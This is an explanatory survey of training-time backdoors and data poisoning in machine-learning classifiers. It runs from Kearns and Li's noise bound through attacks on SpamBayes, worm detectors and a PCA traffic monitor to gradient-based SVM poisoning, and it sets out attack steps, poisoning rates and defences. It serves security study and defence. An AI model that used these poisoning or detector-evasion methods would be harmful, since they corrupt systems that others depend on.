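# Training-time backdoors in classifiers: from poisoned spam filters and support vector machines to image and sentiment models

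## What a training-time backdoor is

A training-time backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning classifier by tampering with its training. The classifier still labels ordinary inputs correctly, but it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular signal appears in the input. For example, a program that reads traffic signs from a car's camera might label stop signs correctly in every photograph its owner tries, but label a stop sign with a yellow square of paper stuck on it as a speed-limit sign. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019) built a classifier with this defect, using a Post-it note as the signal.

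The term "backdoor" comes from ordinary software, where it means a piece of code that lets in anyone who types a secret password. In a classifier, the backdoor is stored in the same learned parameters that classify normal inputs, so nobody can find it by reading the program's code. Attackers can plant one because few developers control every step of training. Many scrape data from the web, rent computing from a cloud provider, or download a model that a stranger has already trained.

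A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and returns one label from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, the parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. The trainer needs a training set, which is a collection of inputs paired with labels, and a loss, a formula whose value grows as the classifier's answer on a sample gets further from that sample's label. Write f for the classifier, θ for its parameters, L for the loss, and (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ) for the n training samples. The trainer looks for the θ that minimises

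(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A poisoned sample has the same weight in this average as a clean one. Afterwards, the trainer or a customer measures accuracy on a held-out test set of labelled inputs that were kept out of training so that the classifier cannot have memorised them.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding or altering training samples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker picks some clean samples at random and inserts a trigger into each. The trigger is a pattern, object, word, phrase or style that will later activate the backdoor. The attacker then changes the label of each of these samples to the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger. Finally, the attacker trains a model on the mixture of clean and poisoned samples, or lets the victim do so. The method is much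 the same across media. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes it for text, with a specific word as the trigger.

### Three attacks that look similar

An availability attack also poisons the training set, but it aims to raise the model's error on inputs in general until the model is useless. Owners tend to notice because the damage usually shows up in standard performance metrics such as accuracy, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. A backdoor attacker tries to keep those metrics unchanged. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) observes that availability attacks tend to work only on simple models such as linear classifiers, because a large network can memorise the bad samples without getting worse on clean ones. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) attributes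 backdoors to that same excess learning ability.

A single-input attack poisons training to change the model's answer on one chosen test input, such as making it classify a particular photograph of an aeroplane as a frog. The attacker doesn't alter that input or use a trigger, and the effect can be very narrow. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, reproduced one such attack that succeeded 92% of the time, but only 7% of the time when they mirrored the chosen photograph left to right. A backdoor attacker doesn't need to choose a photograph in advance, because the trigger is meant to work on any input that carries it.

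Backdoors are most often, and most understandably, confused with adversarial examples, which are altered inputs to a model that was trained without tampering. For example, researchers have made stickers that cause untampered sign classifiers to misread a stop sign, and from the roadside this looks just like the Post-it attack. But someone making an adversarial sticker has to compute a pattern that exploits the finished model, typically by querying it many times. A backdoor attacker can use any sticker, because they chose the pattern before the model existed and then had the model trained to respond to it. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about face recognition. Earlier adversarial attacks needed glasses specially crafted for each wearer, whereas the paper's backdoor responds to an ordinary pair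 that anyone who knows the secret can put on.

Universal adversarial patterns are a borderline case. One fixed pattern fools a model that nobody has tampered with on many different inputs, and an observer who saw only the inputs and outputs could not easily tell this from a backdoor. The difference is that a backdoor is planted during training. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. They expect backdoors to remain possible even if those bugs are fixed, because a classifier's purpose is to recognise properties of inputs and treat them specially.

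| Attack | Tampering with training | Change to the test input | Inputs that go wrong | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Trigger added | Any input with the trigger | Roughly unchanged |
| Availability attack | Yes | None | Inputs in general | Falls |
| Single-input attack | Yes | None | One chosen input | Roughly unchanged |
| Adversarial example | None | Pattern computed against the model | The altered inputs | Unchanged |

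The backdoor attacker therefore has to act twice, once during training and once to present the trigger to the deployed model. The second step constrains the attacker, and the other two kinds of poisoning don't require it.

### What the attacker controls

The weakest attacker can add samples to the training set but can't control their labels. This happens with malware detectors, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, and antivirus software then labels it. This attacker needs clean-label poisoning, in which a human checker would agree with every label.

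An attacker who sets the labels as well as the samples can use dirty-label poisoning, which adds samples with visibly wrong labels. Chen and colleagues consider an insider on a data-collection team who adds a few mislabelled faces but does not tamper with the model directly.

An attacker who runs the training has far more freedom. Gu and colleagues assume a customer who outsources all of the training to an untrusted contractor. The contractor may poison the data, change the learning rate or batch size, or even set parameters by hand. But the contractor must use the customer's chosen architecture (the number, size and type of the network's layers), and the customer will reject a model whose accuracy on held-out data falls below an agreed level.

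The most powerful attacker supplies a finished model for others to download or query. This attacker can even alter the architecture, and the user controls only the steps around the model, such as preprocessing the inputs. Li and colleagues note that defenders have fewer options as the attacker gains more control. A defender who receives a poisoned dataset can clean it, and one who receives a model from a contractor can retrain it briefly on trusted data, but one who only queries a model over the internet can do little except filter the inputs.

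Results cannot be compared directly when the attackers have different levels of control. An attack that works through the data alone also works for an attacker who runs the training, but the reverse may not be true. A 90% success rate from a few added samples may therefore be more alarming than 99% from a contractor who controls the training. The contractor also has little reason to limit the number of poisoned samples. Tsipras and colleagues note that *BadNets* did not closely examine how few poisoned samples would be enough, because its attacker trains the model.

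Attacks differ in what the attacker knows as well as in what the attacker controls. Tsipras and colleagues generally assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure in full, while Chen and colleagues assume no such knowledge. An attacker between these extremes trains a surrogate for the unknown model and crafts the poison against it. The attack can be much less successful when the two models differ. One backdoor attack that Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran succeeded 69% of the time when the victim used the model for which they had crafted the poison, and less than 20% of the time against other architectures.

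### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoor. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

Here x is a test input drawn at random and y its true label. For the attack success rate, let T(x) be the same input with the trigger inserted and t the target label:

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ]

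In practice the experimenter takes every test input whose true label is not t, inserts the trigger, and reports the share that the model labels t.

The condition y ≠ t excludes images that already belong to the target class, which would otherwise inflate the attack's success rate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 images in ten equal classes, and a clean model with 95% accuracy ignores the trigger. The model will assign the target label to about 950 of the 1,000 images in the target class. If these images are counted, an attack that had no effect scores about 9.5%.

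Papers measure an attack's success differently. Chen and colleagues count a prediction only if the network's confidence exceeds 0.85, as a door lock might require, which makes a high success rate harder to reach. They also add a useful third measure, the success rate with a wrong key, since a backdoor keyed to one pair of glasses should not respond to another. Gu and colleagues report error rates on triggered digits measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack. In one of their attacks, the trigger makes the network classify each digit as the next one up, so the formula needs a different target for each class.

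Clean accuracy also needs a comparison, because the absolute figure is not very informative on its own. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) states the attacker's goal as a high attack success rate and clean accuracy comparable to that of a benign model. The image models of Tsipras and colleagues scored 92% when training included random flips and crops of the images and 87% when it did not. The poison had no apparent effect in either case, with one exception described below.

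By the first formula, clean accuracy depends only on the model's answers to inputs without the trigger, so a test on clean data alone cannot reveal a backdoor. Two models that agree on every such input but differ on every input with a yellow square have the same clean accuracy, and a larger clean test set would not distinguish them. The attacker doesn't need to know which images the customer has held back, as long as none of them contains the trigger. This is likely when the trigger rarely occurs by chance.

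Tests on clean data catch poorly made backdoors. When Tsipras and colleagues put the trigger on every training image of the target class, the model came to rely entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class without it. A customer would notice that the model failed on one class in ten.

### Counting the poison

If an attacker poisons 25 images in a training set of 50,000, the poison count is 25 and the poisoning rate, the count divided by the size of the whole training set, is 0.05%. If the set has ten equal classes, each has 5,000 images, so 25 images amount to 0.5% of one class. Researchers report any of these three figures, and a reader who mistakes the share of one class for the share of the whole set will overestimate the poisoning rate by a factor of ten.

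The numbers in the example match those of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research. Tsipras and colleagues use both percentages in one paper, describing 75 poisoned images as 1.5% of a class in the main experiments and as 0.15% of the training set in the appendix, where they reproduce the older dirty-label attack.

Papers also use different denominators for the poisoning rate. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) divides the number of poisoned samples by the number of benign ones instead of by the total. The difference is negligible for 25 images in 50,000, but 5,000 poisoned images among 45,000 benign ones give a rate of 11.1% on that definition and 10% on the usual one. In their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies to the original set, so poison equal to a tenth of the original set makes up one-eleventh of the training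 data. Chen and colleagues give counts instead of a rate, with around 50 poisoned images for their glasses trigger in a pool of some 600,000. However, they draw a new sample of 90 images per person for each pass through the data, so the poisoned share of the pool may differ from the share the network sees in training.

Reporting both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the training set is safest, because a rate of 1% can mean 25 images in 2,500 or 500 in 50,000. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend across the attacks they tried. They concluded that attacks tested on datasets of different sizes can't be compared by percentage alone.

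### Why a backdoor can cost nothing on clean data

A small amount of poisoned training data can add a new rule to a model without disturbing the old ones, mainly because giving weight to a feature that is absent from clean data doesn't reduce accuracy on that data.

In the standard collection of handwritten digits, the bottom right corner of the image is always dark, as Gu and colleagues checked before choosing a bright pixel there as their trigger. A very simple classifier might score each digit by adding up weights for the bright pixels and ignoring the dark ones. The weight on the corner pixel doesn't affect its answers on clean images, because that pixel is never bright in them. An attacker can then add poisoned samples, such as threes, fours and nines that all have a bright corner and the label "seven". Their strokes point to other digits, and the bright corner is the only feature they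 all share. Treating it as strong evidence for "seven" lowers the loss on the poisoned samples without changing the loss on any clean sample, so training on the clean samples does nothing to reduce that weight. A pixel in the middle of the image would be a much worse trigger, because many clean digits have ink there, and treating it as evidence for "seven" would raise the loss on those that aren't sevens.

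The argument does not automatically apply to deep networks, because they do not have a separate weight for each pixel. Gu and colleagues picture the ideal backdoor as a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. The customer's architecture is fixed, so the attacker cannot add a second network and has to find parameters that make the existing one do both jobs.

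## 1993 to 2010: poisoned spam filters, worm detectors and traffic monitors

Theorists studied poisoned training data well before anyone poisoned a working system. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant defined a mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984 and extended it in 1985 to allow for corrupted examples. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (Kearns and Li, 1993) showed how much corruption a learning algorithm can tolerate.

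Their learner asks for examples one at a time. With probability 1 − β it receives an honest one, and with probability β it receives whatever an adversary chooses. This adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the true rule and the learner's internal state. The learner succeeds if its final error rate is below ε on positive and negative examples alike. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee this unless

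β < ε / (1 + ε)

A learner that aims for 90% accuracy (ε = 0.1) can tolerate corruption in fewer than one example in eleven, or about 9%. Neither more data nor a better algorithm raises this limit.

The proof uses two possible rules that disagree about only two rare inputs, u and w. The first rule makes u positive and w negative, and the second does the reverse. Under either rule, whichever of the two inputs is positive makes up a share ε of the positive class. Suppose the first rule is true. When the learner asks for positive examples, it receives a genuine u a fraction (1 − β)ε of the time, and the adversary inserts w a fraction β of the time. If the second rule is true, the adversary inserts u instead and the two frequencies swap. When β equals (1 − β)ε, both cases produce the same data, so the learner can only guess which rule is true. Solving for β gives the limit, ε/(1 + ε).

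Random mistakes do much less harm. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird had already shown that some learners can tolerate any error rate below one half if the errors only flip labels at random. The adversary in Kearns and Li's model also picks the inputs. Learners that see only positive examples are even more fragile. If they must learn a rule of the form "all of these features must be present", chosen from n yes-or-no features, the tolerable rate is below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a 90% accuracy target (ε = 0.1), that is less than one corrupted example in a thousand.

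The limit applies to average error, which a backdoor doesn't change, so it doesn't determine how much poison a backdoor needs. In the proof, however, the amount of poison needed to confuse the learner about u is proportional to how often u appears in honest data. Inputs that carry a trigger almost never appear there, so the same argument suggests that very little poison might be enough to control them. Theorists still use this model of noise, as in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025).

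### The first attacks on working systems

Spam filters were an obvious target, because they learn from incoming mail and anyone can send mail. A Bayesian filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, known as ham, and scores a new message by combining the evidence from its words. John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on one such filter, POPFile, at a spam conference at MIT in 2004. The first padded spam with random words, and only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. The second also hid a remote image in each message so that the sender could detect when a message had arrived. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second filter of his own on the words that had worked. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a short list of words that would get spam past that user's filter.

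People came to call this kind of attack "Bayesian poisoning", but Graham-Cumming's second attack mainly probed the victim's filter and did little to change it. It was also impractical, since a mail program that blocks remote images cuts off the feedback. In a technical report from the same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd did contaminate the training data, by adding common English words to the spam in both the training and test sets. The share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. The filter had begun to treat everyday words as signs of spam, so it marked more legitimate mail as spam.

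In 2006, several groups attacked systems that learn to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Newsome, Karp and Song attacked Polygraph, which learns signatures for worms that change their own code with each copy. One of its methods finds features that the captured samples share and flags traffic that contains all of them, a type of rule that Kearns and Li had analysed. The attacker sends out worms that all carry the same irrelevant features, and Polygraph adds those features to its signature. The attacker then releases copies without them, which no longer match. In the same year, Perdisci and colleagues misled worm-signature generators by deliberately injecting noise.

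Newsome, Karp and Song also proposed the opposite attack, in which the attacker adds features of normal traffic to the worm samples so that the detector later blocks normal traffic with those features. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that nobody had tried this attack on a real system. They built and tested a similar attack for e-mail.

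### Two ways to poison SpamBayes

Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everyone's incoming mail. The attacker can write the body of an e-mail but not its headers, and the victim always labels the attacker's messages as spam. Because that label is correct, the attack would now be called clean-label poisoning. It came years before anyone tried clean-label poisoning on image models.

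SpamBayes gives every word a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam). Let S and H be the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and s and h the numbers of each that contain the word. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

score = (H × s) / (H × s + S × h)

In an inbox with 5,000 messages of each kind, a word that appears in 20 ham messages and 2 spam messages has a score of 0.09, which is good evidence of ham. If the attacker sends 101 messages containing the word, s rises to 103 and the score to 0.83. A more common word that appears in 500 ham and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but the same 101 messages raise its score only to 0.23. A small amount of poison can therefore have a large effect on the many words that the filter has rarely seen.

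In the dictionary attack, each attack message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The Usenet list works better because it includes slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages, or 1% of a training set of 10,000, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of ham. Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter with that error rate.

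The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the attack messages are very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contributes about 6.4 times as many words as all of the original mail. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the number of messages is more visible than the number of words.

The focused attack, a single-input attack in the terms of the previous section, targets one message that the attacker expects the victim to receive. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor who wants a rival's bid to end up in the spam folder sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. Those words then become signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 legitimate messages, using an inbox of 5,000. With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, although the paper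 gives 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the figure was 32%.

Their main defence stopped the dictionary attack but not the focused attack. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on 50 held-out messages, and rejects the new message if it reduces accuracy too much. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4, so a simple cut-off caught all of the dictionary messages with no false alarms. The tests were small, with only 20 messages in each training sample. The focused attack harms the classification of a message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing on held-out mail doesn't reveal it, and backdoors defeat accuracy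 tests for the same reason.

Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds automatically, reasoning that poisoned mail raises all scores together. Legitimate mail no longer landed in the spam folder, but the filter marked almost all spam as "unsure" even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the mail.

Several of the same researchers had proposed a way of classifying such attacks in 2006, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, gave the fuller journal treatment. It asks three things about an attack:

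- **Influence:** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the finished model.
- **Security violation:** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the detector. An availability attack makes the detector block legitimate inputs.
- **Specificity:** A targeted attack aims at particular inputs, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad class of them.

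Under this scheme, both SpamBayes attacks are causative availability attacks, and the focused one is also targeted. "Availability" therefore means something different here than in the previous section, where it meant raising errors on inputs in general. Backdoors are causative, unlike adversarial examples, which are exploratory. A backdoor that lets malware through would also be an integrity attack. The most detailed early study of a causative integrity attack concerned internet traffic.

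### Tilting a traffic monitor

An internet provider's backbone network carries so much data that a flood of traffic aimed at one victim can go unnoticed. Anukool Lakhina and colleagues had proposed a detector that analyzes traffic on all of the links at once. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones.

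The detector represents the network's state in each five-minute slot as a list of numbers, one for the traffic volume on each link. Lakhina and colleagues noticed that normal traffic stays close to a space spanned by very few components. Four were enough for Abilene, an American research network whose data had 54 links. Links rise and fall together over the day, so a few shared patterns account for most of the variation. The detector subtracts the average traffic from each new measurement and splits the rest into a part inside this normal subspace and a residual outside it:

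y = y(normal) + y(residual)

The detector raises an alarm when the squared length of the residual exceeds a threshold. A sudden flood along one route usually does not fit the shared patterns, so it leaves a large residual.

An attacker can exploit PCA because it fits variance regardless of the source. Before a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a victim with traffic, the attacker can send extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route while the detector is training. The chaff raises the variance along that route and tilts the normal subspace towards it. When the attack begins, more of its traffic falls inside the subspace and less is left in the residual.

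For example, suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with variance 9 on the first and 1 on the second, and the detector keeps one component. That component points along the first link, so the residual is the variation on the second. A flood that adds 12 units to the second link leaves a residual of 12. The squared residual is 144, compared with a typical value of about 1, so the detector catches the flood easily.

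Now suppose the attacker sends 10 extra units over the second link in a random tenth of the training slots. This chaff has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9, which raises the second link's total variance to 10. That link then varies more than the first, so the detector's single component points along it. A flood of any size on the second link therefore lies entirely inside the normal subspace and adds nothing to the residual.

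The change is sudden in this example because the links vary independently. Chaff that rises and falls with existing traffic tilts the component gradually. If the attacker adds chaff to the second link equal to a third of the traffic on the first, the second link's variance rises only to 2, but the component rotates by about 20 degrees and the flood's residual shrinks by about 6%. Independent chaff with the same variance would not have rotated the component or shrunk the residual, so an attacker who can observe the traffic has an advantage.

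*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) compares attackers with three levels of knowledge. The attackers can add traffic but cannot delay or discard existing traffic or falsify the network's measurements.

| Attacker | Knows | Adds chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | Nothing about the traffic | A fixed amount in randomly chosen slots |
| Locally informed | The current volume on the link where the chaff enters | Only when that volume is above average, and more the higher it is |
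| Globally informed | The traffic on every link, including future traffic | Amounts computed to help the planned flood most |

The globally informed attacker, who can add chaff anywhere in the network, is unrealistic. Rubinstein and colleagues included this attacker to find the worst case. In their simplified version of the problem, the best solution puts all of the chaff on the route of the planned flood, although it might seem better to manipulate a very large flow that dominates the components and then attack along another route. The locally informed attacker already uses the route of the planned flood and lacks only the information needed to time the chaff perfectly.

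For the main experiments they trained the detector on one poisoned week of Abilene traffic, then simulated a flood on each of the 144 routes in each of the following week's 2,016 time slots. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), an earlier summary of the work, reported that the evasion rate, the share of floods the detector missed, was 4% without poisoning. A locally informed attacker doubled this rate by adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the chosen route, and raised it to 24% by adding 10%. The globally informed attacker reached 38% with a 10% increase, according to the 2009 paper, and over 90% with about 30%.

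An extra 30% of traffic for a week is likely to attract attention. Rubinstein and colleagues considered the locally informed attack a better choice for a real attacker, and used it for many of their remaining experiments. The percentages are averages of the added traffic over the affected links. They are not poisoning rates in the sense of the previous section, because the chaff changes the measurements in existing time slots and adds no training samples.

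The attacker can also start with a little chaff and add more each week. Operators retrain the detector weekly to keep up with changing traffic, and they leave out whatever the previous week's detector flagged. The sudden 10-unit bursts in the two-link example might well have triggered an alarm and never reached the training data. With gradual poisoning, each retrained detector accepts slightly more chaff than the last, so the next week's larger amount gets through. Rubinstein and colleagues called this the boiling frog attack, after the folk tale. With chaff that increased traffic by 5% from week to week, the attacker reached a 50% evasion rate after three weeks.

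That figure comes from a test of the gradual attack on simulated traffic. The 2009 paper used a simulation because the real Abilene data changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker. The attack succeeded even though the simulation kept the weekly pattern constant, which should have made the detector's job easier. But the detector was fragile to begin with, and Ringberg, Soule and colleagues had already found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that such detectors are difficult to tune in practice.

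Keeping more components did not help. The replacement that Rubinstein and colleagues proposed, called ANTIDOTE, changes what the detector means by spread. Ordinary PCA looks for directions with a large standard deviation, and a few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation enormously. ANTIDOTE uses an algorithm called PCA-GRID, which looks for directions with a large median absolute deviation instead:

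spread = 1.486 × median of | value − median value |

The constant makes this agree with the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. In the two-link example, the chaff raises the second link's standard deviation from 1 to about 3.2, above the first link's 3. But nine-tenths of the slots contain no chaff, so the second link's median-based spread rises only to about 1.15 and stays below the first link's. An attacker would have to put chaff in about half the slots to move a median as far as they liked.

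ANTIDOTE also replaces the alarm threshold. The original threshold was calculated as if residuals followed a normal distribution, but the real residuals had many more extreme values. Rubinstein and colleagues instead used a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and fitted it using medians so that the poison could not easily shift the threshold either.

When the attacker put heavy chaff on one route, the main component of ordinary PCA shifted towards that route, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Under moderate poisoning, the original detector distinguished floods from normal traffic little better than chance. ANTIDOTE limited the rise in evasion, rejected more of the contaminated data, and protected nearly all of the routes. It did about as well as ordinary PCA without poisoning, so operators risked little by switching. But it was a defence against attacks that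 inflate variance, and an attacker who knew it used medians might look for another weakness.

### Dragging the centre of normal data

The boiling frog attack raises the more general question of how far an attacker can mislead a detector that keeps learning, but only from inputs it considers normal. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) answers this for a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. The detector stores the average of its training points, the centroid, and flags any new point more than a distance r from it. It updates the centroid with each point it accepts.

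The attacker wants the detector to accept a particular malicious point that is currently too far from the centroid. They know the algorithm and all of its data but can only add new points. The best strategy is to place each point on the boundary, at distance r from the current centroid in the direction of the malicious point. The detector accepts it, the centroid moves a little, and the attacker places the next point on the new boundary.

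If the detector keeps all of its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the centroid by roughly r/n, where n is the initial number of points, and later moves shrink as the total grows. When the total has grown from n to n′, the centroid has moved by at most

r × ln(n′/n)

To move it by 3r when there are 100 points at the start, the attacker needs a total of about 100 × e³, or roughly 2,000 points, of which about 1,900 are poison. Moving it by 6r would take a total of around 40,000. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph had found in 2006 that the number of points needed grows exponentially with distance, which looked like good news for defenders.

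But a detector that never discards old points can't adapt to changing traffic, and most real ones learn from a fixed number of recent points. Kloft and Laskov showed that a fixed window removes the protection. If the window always holds n points, every poisoned point moves the centroid by r/n, however many came before it. With n = 100, a shift of 3r takes 300 points instead of 1,900, and a shift of 6r takes 600. This holds exactly when the detector discounts the old average for each new point, and on average when it discards points at random.

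They also tried discarding the point nearest to the new arrival, but the attack still progressed at a steady rate in simulations with a window of 100 points. In data with many dimensions, it progressed faster than under the simpler rule, even though discarding the nearest point seems safer because it should preserve variety in the data.

Those results assume that the attacker sends all of the traffic. In practice, honest traffic keeps arriving and pulls the centroid back. If the attacker controls a fraction ν of the points, the average shift in Kloft and Laskov's model levels off at ν/(1 − ν) times r, where the two pulls balance. With 10% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centroid by only about 0.11r, however long they continue. A shift of 3r would require 75% of the traffic. Switching off learning when false alarms become too common restricts the attacker further. Kloft and Laskov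 reported that experiments with real web traffic and real exploits matched their bounds.

For this detector, the attacker's share of the data matters more in the long run than the number of poisoned points. This is because the detector is an average, so clean data always counteract the poison. Clean data don't counteract a backdoor in a more flexible model in the same way, because they don't contain the trigger.

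### How close these attacks come to backdoors

The attack on the traffic monitor is the closest of these to a backdoor in purpose. Like a backdoor attacker, the attacker has to act twice, and the first step only serves to make the second succeed. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) use it in *Integrity Attack Case Study* as their main example of poisoning that helps an attacker evade detection.

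The attack has no trigger, though. The chaff only makes the detector more likely to miss floods along one route, and the attacker can't hide a different flood by adding a signal to it. The attack also doesn't depend on a secret. Someone else's flood on the same route would benefit equally, and an operator who simulated floods on every route, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, would find the blind spot without knowing anything about the attack. The poison also harms normal performance by upsetting the balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

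The worm and spam attacks are less like backdoors in their aims but more like them in their mechanism. Polygraph learned to rely on features that the attacker had planted, and the attacker evaded it by leaving them out, whereas a backdoor attacker evades detection by adding the planted feature. An attacker could probably have put an ordinary backdoor in SpamBayes by getting messages full of invented words into the training set as ham. The filter would then score those words as strong evidence of ham, and adding enough of them to later spam might get it into the inbox. Legitimate mail wouldn't contain the words, so the filter would treat other messages much as before. Nelson and colleagues noted that poison labelled as ham could enable more powerful attacks that deliver spam, but they restricted their own attacker to poison labelled as spam.

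Most detectors in this period were simple enough that researchers could work out the best poison with a formula or a short argument. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) described earlier poisoning research as limited to simple anomaly detectors, which is fair except that it overlooks SpamBayes. The paper studied support vector machines, for which the attacker has to compute the most damaging training point.

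## 2012 to 2017: computing the most damaging training point

A support vector machine (SVM) sorts inputs into two classes by drawing the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. With classes labelled +1 and −1, it gives each input x a score

f(x) = w · x + b

where w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. The sign of the score decides the class, and inputs that score exactly zero form the boundary. With two features, the boundary is a straight line.

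The gap is called the margin, and it lies between the inputs that score −1 and those that score +1. Its width is 2/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so smaller weights give a wider margin. Real classes overlap, so training also tolerates points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, at a cost called the hinge loss:

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − y × f(x))

A point with label +1 costs nothing if it scores 2, but it costs 0.6 if it scores 0.4 and 4 if it scores −3. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

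½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the hinge losses)

A larger C makes the SVM try harder to fit every training point, including poisoned ones.

The best weights are always a weighted sum of the training points:

w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙyₙxₙ

Each α is between 0 and C. Points on the correct side and outside the margin have an α of zero, and deleting them wouldn't change the classifier. The remaining points are the support vectors. Those inside the margin or on the wrong side have the maximum α of C, while those exactly on the edge of the margin generally have a value in between. A poisoned point can affect the classifier only if it becomes a support vector.

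The score depends on the training points only through dot products, which measure how similar two inputs are. Replacing the dot product with another measure of similarity, called a kernel, lets an SVM draw curved boundaries. The popular RBF kernel is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

### Predicting how the boundary will move

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov studied an attacker who adds a single training point in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. The attacker fixes the point's label and then looks for the position x_c that does the most damage. To measure damage, the attacker sets aside some clean, labelled inputs as a validation set and adds up the hinge losses on them:

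maximise over x_c: sum over the validation set of max(0, 1 − y × f_c(x))

Here f_c is the SVM trained on the clean data and the poisoned point together. Each position of the poisoned point produces a different f_c, so an attacker trying positions one at a time would have to train a new SVM for each. With 784-pixel images, there are too many possible positions to try.

The attacker can use the SVM's optimality conditions to predict the effect of moving the poisoned point without retraining the SVM. After training, every support vector with an α strictly between 0 and C satisfies y × f(x) = 1, and the products α × y add up to zero over the whole training set. These equations must still hold if the point moves slightly and the SVM is retrained. Differentiating them gives a system of linear equations for the changes in b and in the αs between 0 and C, with one equation for each unknown. By solving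 it, the attacker can predict how the classifier, and therefore the validation loss, will change.

For example, let C be 0.5, and suppose the clean data are two points at (1, 0) with label +1 and two at (−1, 0) with label −1. The SVM learns w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so the boundary is the vertical axis. The attacker adds a point at (0, h) with label −1. This point is inside the margin, so its α is 0.5 and it contributes −0.5h to the second weight. The clean points must keep their scores of +1 and −1, which holds the first weight at 1 and b at 0. The poisoned classifier is therefore

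f(x) = x₁ − 0.5h × x₂

Raising the poisoned point tilts the boundary by a predictable amount. At h = 1, a genuine positive at (1, 3) scores −0.5 instead of 1, so the SVM misclassifies it.

The formula stops working when h reaches about 1.4. The poisoned point then scores −1, which puts it on the edge of the margin, and its α starts to fall. Increasing h further makes the boundary tilt less. In general, the equations are valid only while no point enters or leaves the edge of the margin, so the attacker has to take small steps.

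The full algorithm is:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from one class and give it the other class's label.
3. Add this point to the training data and update the SVM, starting from the previous solution to save time.
4. Use the linear equations to find the direction in which moving the point increases the validation loss fastest.
5. Move the point a small, fixed distance in that direction.
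6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the loss stops increasing noticeably.

If the starting point is too close to the region where its new label would be correct, it may stop being a support vector. Moving it then has no effect, so the algorithm gets stuck. The algorithm may also stop at a position that is better than nearby positions but not the best overall.

Biggio and colleagues' method also works with non-linear kernels, and it changes the input itself. Earlier attacks on such classifiers computed the poison's position in the abstract space that the kernel defines, and an attacker has no practical way to turn that position into a real input.

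### One poisoned image among a hundred

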